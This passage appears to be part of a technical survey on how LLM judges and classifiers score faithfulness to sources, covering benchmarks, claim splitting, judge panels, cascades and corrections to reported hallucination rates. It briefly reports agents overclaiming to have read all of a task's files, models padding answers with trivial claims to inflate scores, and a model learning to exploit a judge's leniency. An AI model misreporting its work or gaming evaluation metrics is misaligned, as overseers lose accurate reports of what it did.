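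The judge's balanced accuracy depends on how the middle categories are treated, even though its verdicts stay the same. It is 84.0 percent when those categories are excluded. Merging them as FaithBench does gives a keep rate of 226 out of 287 and a catch rate of 360 out of 463, for a balanced accuracy of 78.2 percent. A strict reading of faithfulness would count Benign summaries as unsupported, along with Questionable and Unwanted ones, which gives 79.4 percent.

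Excluding the middle cases makes sense for testing whether an evaluator can handle clear ones. But a deployed evaluator has to give a verdict on every summary, and this judge's verdicts on the Benign summaries split 50 to 34.

Offering the judge a third option, "benign", did not solve the problem. The judge chose it for only 10 of the 84 Benign summaries, calling 51 of the others consistent and 23 unwanted. It also called 18 Unwanted summaries benign, so it applied the label to more real errors than harmless additions. The judge made these mistakes even though it had been given human examples of the distinction. Tamber and colleagues therefore kept FaithJudge to two-way verdicts.

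### Wrong and disputed labels

People also have trouble with the middle categories. Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with a statistic that corrects for luck, such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. FaithBench uses a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, with the same reference points. Alpha was 0.749 for the Consistent and Unwanted labels alone. It fell to 0.679 with Benign as a third class, and to 0.582 with Questionable as the third class and Benign counted as Consistent. These figures follow a round of discussion. When annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

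Many benchmarks have no middle category, so their annotators had to label disputed claims as either supported or unsupported. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four LLMs checked each example. If at least one disagreed with the original label, and three other LLM judges found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers examined the example. Of the 344 examples that reached this stage, they judged 117 to be mislabeled and 159 to be ambiguous, and concluded that the model was wrong on the other 68. The two researchers agreed only 52.4 percent of the time in the first round.

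Incomplete or indirect context, such as a document that gives only part of a person's name, accounted for 38 percent of the ambiguous cases. Vague wording accounted for 30 percent, and 20 percent depended on background knowledge. One news summary mentioned the "Red Devils" where the article had "United". A football fan knows that both names mean Manchester United and would call the summary supported, but another reader might not. Most of the remaining cases involved rounding, such as whether 1000.3 supports "1000".

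Cleaning the labels changed the models' ranking. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth of nine, behind three larger general models that it had previously beaten. The audit method probably explains part of the fall. An example could be corrected or removed only if at least one of the four LLMs used to check the labels disagreed with its label, so the cleaning tended to favor models that reason like those LLMs. Errors that all four shared with the original annotators remained in the data.

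About 16 percent of the audited examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full datasets. They had already filtered out many vague statements, which would lower the figure. They had also balanced the sample between supported and unsupported examples, which would raise it because most of the doubtful labels were on unsupported examples.

The results for individual datasets are more troubling. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the audit reduced the number of summaries labeled unsupported from 47 to 21. If a similar share of the 57 in the full test set is doubtful, some of the "missed errors" there are not errors. In the ExpertQA sample, the number of claims labeled unsupported fell from 50 to 29, and 14 of the 100 claims were ambiguous, the most in any LLM-AggreFact dataset. This supports the suspicion that ExpertQA's labels lower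 scores, although the auditors were the paper's authors and not specialists in medicine or law.

### Refusals

An assistant that replies "the documents don't say" has made no claim about the drug, so neither "supported" nor "not supported" fits well. The reply is right if the user asked about strokes, which the documents don't cover, and wrong if the user asked how many adults the trial enrolled, because the documents give that number. An evaluator must therefore check whether the documents contain an answer, which is a separate task from checking a claim.

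Researchers have dealt with refusals in at least four ways. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that look for hallucinations in a model's internal activity. To label their data, they had GPT-4o sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then merged abstaining with correct. They argue that sorting abstentions separately first stops the judge from confusing an admission of ignorance with a false statement. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, counts "I don't know" as an error but not as a hallucination. Vectara's leaderboard leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate, and its original version treated any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. Tamber and colleagues' leaderboard, based on FaithJudge, counts as hallucinated any response that fails to summarize the article.

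Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, hallucinates on 10 and refuses 30.

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 10% |
| Count them as errors of another kind | 10%, plus 30% other errors |
| Leave them out | 14% |
| Count them as hallucinated | 40% |

Giving refusals and correct answers the same label is reasonable for detecting false statements. It would be a poor way to measure an assistant, because a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

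### When two labels are enough

Using only two labels has advantages. The people who build an evaluator have to define failure, a program can follow a simple rule for what to do next, and people can apply the labels consistently if the definition is good. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators followed a written protocol and compared answers with verified ones, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. Valjakka and colleagues, whose annotators also had a written standard, report a kappa of 0.81.

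FaithBench's higher agreement on two labels (0.749) is weaker evidence because it leaves out the cases that people argue about. Making annotators choose one of the two labels in those cases would hide their disagreement without resolving it.

Two labels are easiest to justify when every failure leads to the same action and the source is meant to be complete. A hospital might hold back any patient leaflet containing a statement that its approved text doesn't support. The claim about dropouts and the remark about stroke would both send the leaflet to a pharmacist, and the hospital would want that even if an added statement were true. A research assistant that searches the web needs a finer distinction, because it has to decide whether to correct a claim using the page it has or look for another page.

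## How does an LLM judge produce a faithfulness score?

An LLM judge does the same job as a classifier but works from written instructions. The developer puts the source and the answer into a prompt, describes what counts as support, and asks for a verdict. Some judges rate the whole answer on a scale, some count how many of its claims the source supports, and some pass or fail each answer so that the developer can report the share that passed.

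### Rating the whole answer

The simplest prompt asks for a number, such as 1 for an answer that the source barely supports and 5 for one that it supports fully. G-Eval, a widely copied method from 2023, has the judge reason in writing before it fills in the rating. It then makes use of the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next token. With p(s) for the probability of rating s,

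rating = Σ s × p(s), summed over the ratings 1 to 5

If a judge gave the blood pressure answer a 0.6 probability of a 3 and a 0.4 probability of a 4, the rating would be 3.4. *Verdict* (2025), a paper on software for building judges, reports a correlation of 0.514 between G-Eval's ratings and human ratings of summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. A correlation of 1 would mean G-Eval and the human raters ranked the summaries identically.

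A reader can't tell from a 3.4 whether the judge objected to one serious error or to several small ones. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a paper on language models for finance, uses a judge prompt that bases the rating on the share of claims supported. The judge lists the claims, labels each one, and divides the number supported by the total. A result above 0.90 gets a 5, above 0.75 a 4, above 0.50 a 3 and above 0.30 a 2. The blood pressure answer, with three of its five claims supported, would get a 3, and so would an answer with three of four supported.

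The same prompt requires the judge to label contradicted claims separately from claims without evidence, and to copy up to two short quotations with the identifier of the document they came from. The judge's output therefore contains most of what an editor would need to correct the answer, but a dashboard that displays only the 3 omits these details.

### Counting supported claims

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made counting popular. They had language models write biographies, split each biography into statements containing one fact apiece, and measured the share of statements that Wikipedia supported. RAGAS, an open-source tool by Shahul Es and colleagues, compares the statements with the passages that the system retrieved, so it measures faithfulness to those passages. It works in three steps:

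1. The judge rewrites the answer as a list of claims that make sense on their own.
2. The judge compares each claim with the retrieved text and returns 1 if the text supports it and 0 if not.
3. A program divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims.

claim-fraction score = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

The blood pressure answer scores 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, because the claims about dropouts and stroke each count as 0. The score also depends on the first step, since another judge might split the same answer into six claims.

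In TruLens, another open-source tool, the faithfulness score is called groundedness. TruLens splits the answer into sentences, has an LLM grade how well the source supports each one, and averages the grades into a number between 0 and 1. A half-supported sentence can get partial credit, whereas RAGAS scores each claim as either 1 or 0. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) points out that both tools only produce a score, so the developer has to decide whether that score is good enough to release the system.

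The second step does not require a large model. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that groups run on their own computers. Sending questions to an outside judge would expose private data, so the assistant checks each claim with a small MiniCheck classifier. The developers first tested the classifier on human-labeled responses from RAGTruth. Given one faithful and one unfaithful response to a question, it ranked the faithful one higher 95 percent of the time. On RAGTruth's other two tasks, summaries and business descriptions, it did so only 71 and 72 percent of the time.

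*LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared three ways of judging answers about Romanian public administration. The RAGAS method, which counts claims, was the best for faithfulness, with 96 percent alignment when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Ranking answers against each other worked better for relevance.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the source only partly covers, reports a less favorable result. Its author labeled 20 answers by hand and found that 15 added claims beyond the source. RAGAS, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its judge, scored all 20 below 1, and no threshold separated the five answers without added claims from the rest. Labeling every answer faulty would have been just as accurate as using RAGAS. The study's own judge agreed with the author on 19 of the 20 answers, but the author also designed that judge, and the sample is very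 small.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark scores models by the share of their answers that contain no unsupported claim at all. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe 1,719 prompts, each with a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Google keeps half of the prompts private to make cheating harder. Medicine, law, technology and finance supply most of the documents. Three LLMs act as judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score comes from four steps:

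1. Each judge decides whether the answer meets the user's request. If all three decide that it doesn't, the answer is disqualified.
2. Each judge passes the answer only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. A greeting, for example, needs none.
3. For each judge, a program computes the share of answers that passed, counting disqualified answers as failures.
4. The program averages the three shares.

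Let *eᵢ* be 0 if answer *i* is disqualified and 1 otherwise, and let *gᵢⱼ* be 1 if judge *j* passes answer *i* and 0 if not. For *N* answers,

score = (1 ÷ 3*N*) × Σⱼ Σᵢ *eᵢgᵢⱼ*

The blood pressure answer would fail with any judge that noticed the claim about dropouts or the claim about stroke.

Without the first step, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company faced challenges. That reply is grounded in the document but useless to the user. Disqualifying such answers lowered scores by 1 to 5 percent and dropped Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

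The benchmark uses three judges because the judges are also among the models being scored. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23 percent higher on average than those of other models. The table shows the share of answers on the public half of the benchmark that each judge passed, before disqualification.

| Answers written by | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
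|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 87.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Gemini and Claude each ranked their own answers first, but GPT-4o ranked its own last. Some judges were stricter than others on all three sets of answers, and this had a bigger effect. For each set, the most lenient judge's score was 14 to 16 points above the strictest judge's.

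The judges' error rates account for much of this. On about 400 answers with human labels, Gemini passed 95 percent of the grounded answers and caught 44 percent of the ungrounded ones. Claude passed 89 percent and caught 55 percent, and GPT-4o passed 83 percent and caught 68 percent. If 85 percent of a model's answers were grounded, these error rates would produce scores of 89 percent from Gemini, 82 from Claude and 75 from GPT-4o, which are close to those in the table. The average of the three, 82, is closer to the true 85 than GPT-4o's score is, but only because Gemini's leniency happens to offset GPT-4o's strictness.

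At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6 percent, and OpenAI's o1-preview came last of nine models with 61.7 percent. Google created the benchmark, but that probably doesn't explain the lead, because GPT-4o also ranked two Gemini models highest when it was the judge. In December 2025, Google released version 2, with newer judges, as part of a broader set of factuality benchmarks. Changing the judges can change the scores even when the answers stay the same, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

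### Showing the judge human-marked errors

The judges described so far get instructions but no examples. FaithJudge, by Tamber and colleagues, also shows the judge other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by human annotators, before it rates a new one. Each mark includes the faulty words, the relevant part of the article, and the annotators' label.

On FaithBench, the best judge was o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent with the examples. The best evaluator without them was the same model using the FACTS Grounding prompt, at 68.8 percent.

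| Judge | Best result without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

With examples, even the small Qwen-2.5-7B beat every judge without them. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve with examples, so a judge apparently needs some ability to use the marks in them. Adding more examples mostly helped o3-mini-high catch more errors, though false alarms also rose slightly.

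The examples also improved the ranking of the ten models that wrote the summaries. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ranked six in the opposite order from the human annotators, while Vectara's leaderboard reversed 16.

FaithJudge needs annotated answers for every source. A leaderboard can provide them because it reuses the same articles for each new model, so the annotation only has to be done once. An assistant that answers from search results can't, because nobody has marked errors in earlier answers about those documents. The 84.0 percent figure therefore doesn't show how well the same judge would do on new material.

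### How stable is the verdict?

The evidence that judges favor models from their own family is weaker for grounding than the FACTS result suggests. When Tamber and colleagues gave three judges human examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 faulty answers from o3-mini-high and 31 of its own, while o3-mini-high ranked Gemini first. The examples may reduce favoritism.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* shows that a lenient judge can appear to favor its own answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, Haiku's own answers scored 0.10 better than another model's on the study's main measure. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the lead disappeared (−0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.08). Sonnet found many more added claims in both models' answers, so Haiku had probably been lenient in general. But both judges come from Anthropic, and the study did not test a judge from another company.

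The choice of judge model also matters outside grounding. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varied the model, the prompt and the rating scale, and found that the model was the largest source of disagreement.

The choice of prompt can still determine whether a judge is useful at all. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on the human-labeled answers. Four of the results for GPT-4o are below, restated as keep and catch rates.

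| Instructions to GPT-4o | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one verdict on the whole answer | 99% | 6% | 53% |
| Label each sentence and quote the document | 88% | 47% | 68% |
| The same, but be very strict | 83% | 68% | 75% |
| Be very strict, then check each label again | 61% | 82% | 72% |

When asked for a single verdict, GPT-4o passed nearly everything. The second and third prompts are almost identical, differing mainly in a paragraph that tells the judge to be strict. That paragraph does not work well for every model. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 35 percent of the grounded answers, and that model did best with a looser prompt.

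One remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and combine the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ways of doing this on three datasets with human scores. A majority rule, which keeps a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it, had correlations with the human scores of 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a plain average. This comparison is biased toward the majority rule, which leaves out items where no score has a majority, and those are likely to be the hard ones. When the researchers used the average for those items, the majority rule beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

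Rerunning an identical prompt changes a judge's verdicts less. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents admitted to reading only some of a task's files. The judge gave eight verdicts on each of 774 cases. All eight agreed in 91.1 percent of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time. In most of the split cases, the verdicts differed on whether the agent had claimed to read everything or had merely failed to mention the unread files.

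Small shifts in score can still matter when systems are close. Do Rosario and Atef ran Jev twice on the same 495 claims, and its balanced accuracy was 72.4 percent the first time and 73.3 percent the second. That 0.9-point difference is larger than the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra in the paper's comparison.

A judge can also make the same mistake consistently. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, six models from five families reviewed 100 verdicts by the paper's judge. They largely confirmed the verdicts of "correct", "wrong" and "abstain", but the majority moved 19 of the 24 "partial" verdicts to another category. The judge had used "partial" for any incomplete answer, which was not what the instructions meant, and rerunning it would not have revealed this.

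### Panels of judges

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a vote among several cheap ones could correct most of them. An early panel of smaller models cost a seventh as much as GPT-4, according to *Verdict*. But LLMs learn from much the same text, and their errors overlap. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies how panels fail, puts the typical correlation between judges at 0.3 to 0.7. When every pair of *n* judges has correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent judges:

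effective judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.3, three judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, ten to 2.7, and 32 to 3.1. At that ρ, no panel could exceed 3.3, however large it was. When ρ is 0.7, 32 judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 LLM judges on three sets of entailment questions. Judged by its right and wrong answers, the panel was worth about two independent votes. Judged by how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion, it was worth 2.3 to 6.5 people. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found little benefit from using more than three judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven panels that used graded ratings, which suggests that they shared mistakes.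 A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels that judge facts without seeing a source, and checks their approvals against evidence when the risk of shared error is high.

Panels of judges have often scored faithfulness no better than their best member. Tamber and colleagues found that majority votes among three and four FaithJudge models scored 80.7 and 80.2 percent on FaithBench, below o3-mini-high's 84.0, though voting helped on some other datasets. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a system that picks a jury for each item scored 0.54 for groundedness and the best single judge scored 0.56, a difference within the margin of error. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore, a panel of three models, with its strongest member, Reader C, on 2,992 claims. The panel was ahead by 0.37 points, with an interval from −0.66 to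 1.37. It accepted more supported claims than Reader C but caught fewer unsupported ones, because it counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree.

The stronger argument for a panel is its price. RAIM, by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Hobbs and Hinson describe how it uses logistic regression, which gives each judge's output *xᵢ* a weight *wᵢ* and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

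p(supported) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀))

The method learns the weights and the constant *b* from labeled examples, and scores each item with weights learned only from other items. A judge that adds nothing new can get a weight near zero, whereas a plain vote would count it in full. On eight faithfulness benchmarks, RAIM scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy than a frontier judge, at about 1/64 of the price. It also uses the judges' outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member, which is useful because panels often don't.

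Giving models different roles is a poor substitute for using different judges. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared single judges with "tribunals", in which several model calls play different roles in a hearing, on 300 claims with fixed evidence. A single judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 62 percent of the claims. One tribunal was right on 54 percent and used about 16,500 tokens per claim. The single judge recognized seven of the 45 claims on which the evidence conflicted, and the tribunals recognized none. A larger judge from the same family was less accurate than the small one, at 52 percent.

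### Passing uncertain claims to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap model judges each claim first, and an expensive model judges it only if the first verdict is uncertain. The cascade of Jev and GPT-6 Astra described by do Rosario and Atef had about the same balanced accuracy as Astra alone. It cost a third as much because only about a third of the claims went to Astra.

But the cascade passed 19.2 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with Astra's 14.1 percent. It also cost 61 times as much as Jev for a gain of 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error.

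Sending claims to Astra at random worked just as well as choosing them by Jev's confidence. Jev's confidence is informative, since on the 35 percent of claims where Jev was most confident, it passed only 2.1 percent of the unsupported ones. But the claims Jev gets wrong are probably also hard for Astra. Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 claims, and Astra was wrong on 66 of those, compared with about 22 if their errors had been unrelated. Even a perfect rule for choosing which claims to send could have corrected only 34 of Jev's errors. Astra was also wrong on 41 claims that Jev got right, so sending those would have added errors.

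A developer choosing a cheap judge should look at the direction of its errors as well as its accuracy. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges with similar overall scores differed substantially in how often they passed bad citations and rejected good ones. A model trained on a judge's verdicts would learn to exploit the judge's leniency or avoid its strictness. The study concludes that a judge calibrated against human labels doesn't have to be the most expensive model available.

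## What differences does a single score fail to show?

The blood pressure answer has a claim-fraction score of 0.6, because the two documents support three of its five claims. Suppose a second assistant replaces the false claim that nobody stopped taking the drug with the claim that high blood pressure often has no symptoms, which is true but appears in neither document. The second answer also scores 0.6, even though it contradicts nothing.

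The score can also rise without the answer improving. An evaluator might split "the trial enrolled 240 adults" into three claims: that a trial took place, that the participants were adults, and that there were 240 of them. Or the assistant might add five trivial claims that the documents support, such as that the drug has a maker.

| Change to the original answer | Supported claims | All claims | Score |
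|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Replace the false claim with a harmless absent one | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Split the enrolment claim into three | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Add five trivial supported claims | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Add the placebo result | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

An answer about a drug can omit the placebo result without lowering its score, because only claims that appear in the answer count. Including the result would raise the score, but no more than stating that the drug has a manufacturer would.

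### Claim splitting

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested how the method of splitting text into claims affects FActScore. It applied six methods to the same biographies of 500 people, written by twelve language models. Across the six methods, the average score ranged from 24.1 to 35.3 percent, and the average number of claims per biography from 20 to 44.

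Most of the range in scores comes from one bad method, which split sentences by their grammar and produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". With that method, GPT-4 fell from first place to third. The other five methods used a prompted language model to split sentences and gave scores between 33.0 and 35.3 percent, although one produced more than twice as many claims as another. Finer splitting therefore changed the average over thousands of biographies very little, though it can change the score of a single answer a lot, as in the example.

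A model can also raise its average score by padding its answers with vague facts that are almost certain to be true, or by repeating a safe fact in different words. *Core* (2024) identifies both tricks and, to prevent them, counts only claims that are informative and unique. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied this filter to biographies, every splitting method ended up with an average of 19 to 25 claims.

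The best size for a claim is hard to choose. *TriQua* (2026) notes that one wrong year makes a whole claim fail even if its other details are right, but that splitting every detail into its own claim may remove context the evaluator needs. For example, "Two people stopped" doesn't specify whether they were taking the drug or the placebo.

Splitting claims into smaller facts doesn't reliably make verdicts more accurate either. *MiniCheck* found no consistent gain from it, at two to four times the cost. The quality of the split seems to matter more than whether claims are split at all. With the same verifier, *CREDENCE* (2026) got more accurate verdicts from its own splits than from FActScore's on all five datasets, by 1 to 22 points. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and can do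 harm when it doesn't.

### Omissions and important claims

A claim-fraction score gives every claim the same weight, so an error in the main point lowers the score no more than an error in an aside. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested the consequences on answers to 6,733 questions. They had GPT-4o remove the most important piece of information from each answer, or make it false, while changing as little else as possible. When the question was how many planets the solar system has, one altered answer listed the planets but omitted the number, and another gave the number as nine.

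| Measure (percent) | Original answer | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, open-ended questions | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| FActScore, questions with one right answer | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital claims only, questions with one right answer | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Vital facts included, questions with one right answer | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Removing the key information had almost no effect on FActScore, and making it false lowered the score by only about five or six points. For the third row, GPT-4o labeled each claim by its importance to the question, and only the vital claims counted toward the score. With this change, false key information lowered the score by 24 points.

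Omissions still didn't show, because an evaluator can't check a missing claim. Detecting them requires a list of facts that a good answer should contain, which the last row uses. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also scores answers against reference facts, weighted by importance. Such lists work best when a question has a definite answer. It is unclear, for example, whether a birthplace is vital to a biography, and 87 percent of the unaltered answers to open-ended questions lacked at least one fact labeled vital.

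Evaluators may also be less accurate on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Human annotators labeled each claim's truth and importance. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "it is free" would be a direct answer, and "the hospital may charge for treatment" would be supplementary. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers.

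Six models then checked the claims against the web pages that the annotators had relied on.

| Model | Accuracy, all claims | Direct answers | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |

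All six models were less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 points, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but was the least accurate of the top four on direct answers. The mix of true and false claims was almost the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. Direct answers were possibly harder because they dealt with the points on which people had been misled, while the supplementary claims were often general background.

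Niwa and colleagues also found that a model's score depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. LLM-jp-4 judged 54 percent of claims supported when the prompt contained only the claim, the date and the relevant passage. It judged 93 percent supported when the prompt also included the question and the full answer, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. The two commercial models were much less affected.

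### Equal accuracy, different errors

GauntletScore and Reader C had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 80.0 and 79.6 percent, on the 2,992 claims that Hobbs and Hinson used to compare them. GauntletScore accepted 82.5 percent of the supported claims and rejected 77.5 percent of the unsupported ones. Reader C was stricter, accepting 79.7 percent of the supported claims and rejecting 79.5 percent of the unsupported ones.

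Two evaluators with the same score can make very different errors. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five evaluators on the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and flagged 53 percent of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy, but its two percentages were nearly the reverse.

The two evaluators also flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the benchmark into 14 sets, and on five of them, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one evaluator were flagged by both. A developer who reads the flagged claims to decide what to fix could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the evaluator.

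### Errors in reported hallucination rates

An evaluator's keep and catch rates determine how far its reported hallucination rate is from the true one. It reports the unsupported claims that it catches plus the supported claims that it wrongly flags:

reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − keep rate)

With Reader A's average rates on LLM-AggreFact, 89.1 percent kept and 66.6 percent caught, an evaluator would report the following.

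| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 13.7% |
| 10% | 16.5% |
| 25% | 24.8% |
| 40% | 33.2% |

When the true error rate is 5 percent, about three quarters of the flagged claims are false alarms. Doubling the true rate to 10 percent raises the reported rate by less than three points, so a model with twice as many errors looks only slightly worse. Above a true rate of roughly 25 percent, the evaluator reports too few errors instead of too many.

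These figures are illustrative and don't describe HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard. HHEM has reported hallucination rates as low as 5.6 percent, which would be impossible with Reader A's error rates, so it must wrongly flag fewer faithful summaries than Reader A does.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

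true rate = (reported rate + keep rate − 1) ÷ (keep rate + catch rate − 1)

If the reported rate is 13.7 percent, the corrected rate is (0.137 + 0.891 − 1) ÷ (0.891 + 0.666 − 1), or 0.028 ÷ 0.557, which is 5 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using this correction for LLM judges and reporting a confidence interval with the result.

The correction requires an evaluator that does better than guessing, because at 50 percent balanced accuracy the denominator is zero. It also requires keep and catch rates measured on human-labeled claims, and those rates must be the same on the new claims. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) further assumes that the labeled claims and the new ones are independent samples.

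Dividing by a number below 1 magnifies errors in the measured rates. If Reader A's keep rate on one model's answers were 88.1 percent instead of 89.1 percent, a true rate of 5 percent would come out as 6.7 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the problem grows as the evaluator gets weaker. It also warns against using one set of keep and catch rates to compare several models, because the evaluator may make more errors on some models' answers than on others'.

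Godbole and Jia found that an evaluator's error can depend on which model wrote the text. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4-turbo as the evaluator overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models but by only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. One likely cause is that evaluators rely on shared wording. They tended to pass unsupported claims that copied the source's phrases and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it. A model that paraphrases a lot would therefore have more of its supported claims rejected than one that copies.

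Evaluators with the same balanced accuracy can misjudge whole systems in opposite directions. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, and a small MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. Counting whole summaries raised these errors to 18.3 and 21.2 points, because one wrong verdict on a claim can change the verdict on a summary.

The evaluators did somewhat better at ranking systems. GPT-4-turbo was wrong about 26 percent of the pairs of systems, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was wrong about 20 percent. Each time, the evaluator either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels did show. No evaluator ranked the significantly worse system higher.

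Godbole and Jia then tested the correction formula on RAGTruth, with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as the evaluator. They measured the evaluator's keep and catch rates on one model's output and used them to correct the estimated error rates of five other models. They also tried moving the evaluator's threshold, either to match the labeled model's true error rate or to maximize balanced accuracy. The table gives the average distance from the true error rate, in percentage points.

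| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Formula | Threshold set to match the true rate | Threshold set for best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four parts. It did worst when the labeled output came from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the fewest errors, because that output had so few unsupported claims for measuring the catch rate. Setting the threshold to match the true rate helped on all four parts, but setting it for the best balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. So the threshold that gives an evaluator its best benchmark score can be a poor choice for estimating how often a model hallucinates. The safest way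 to compare two models is to have people label a sample of claims from both.

### What a judge's number means

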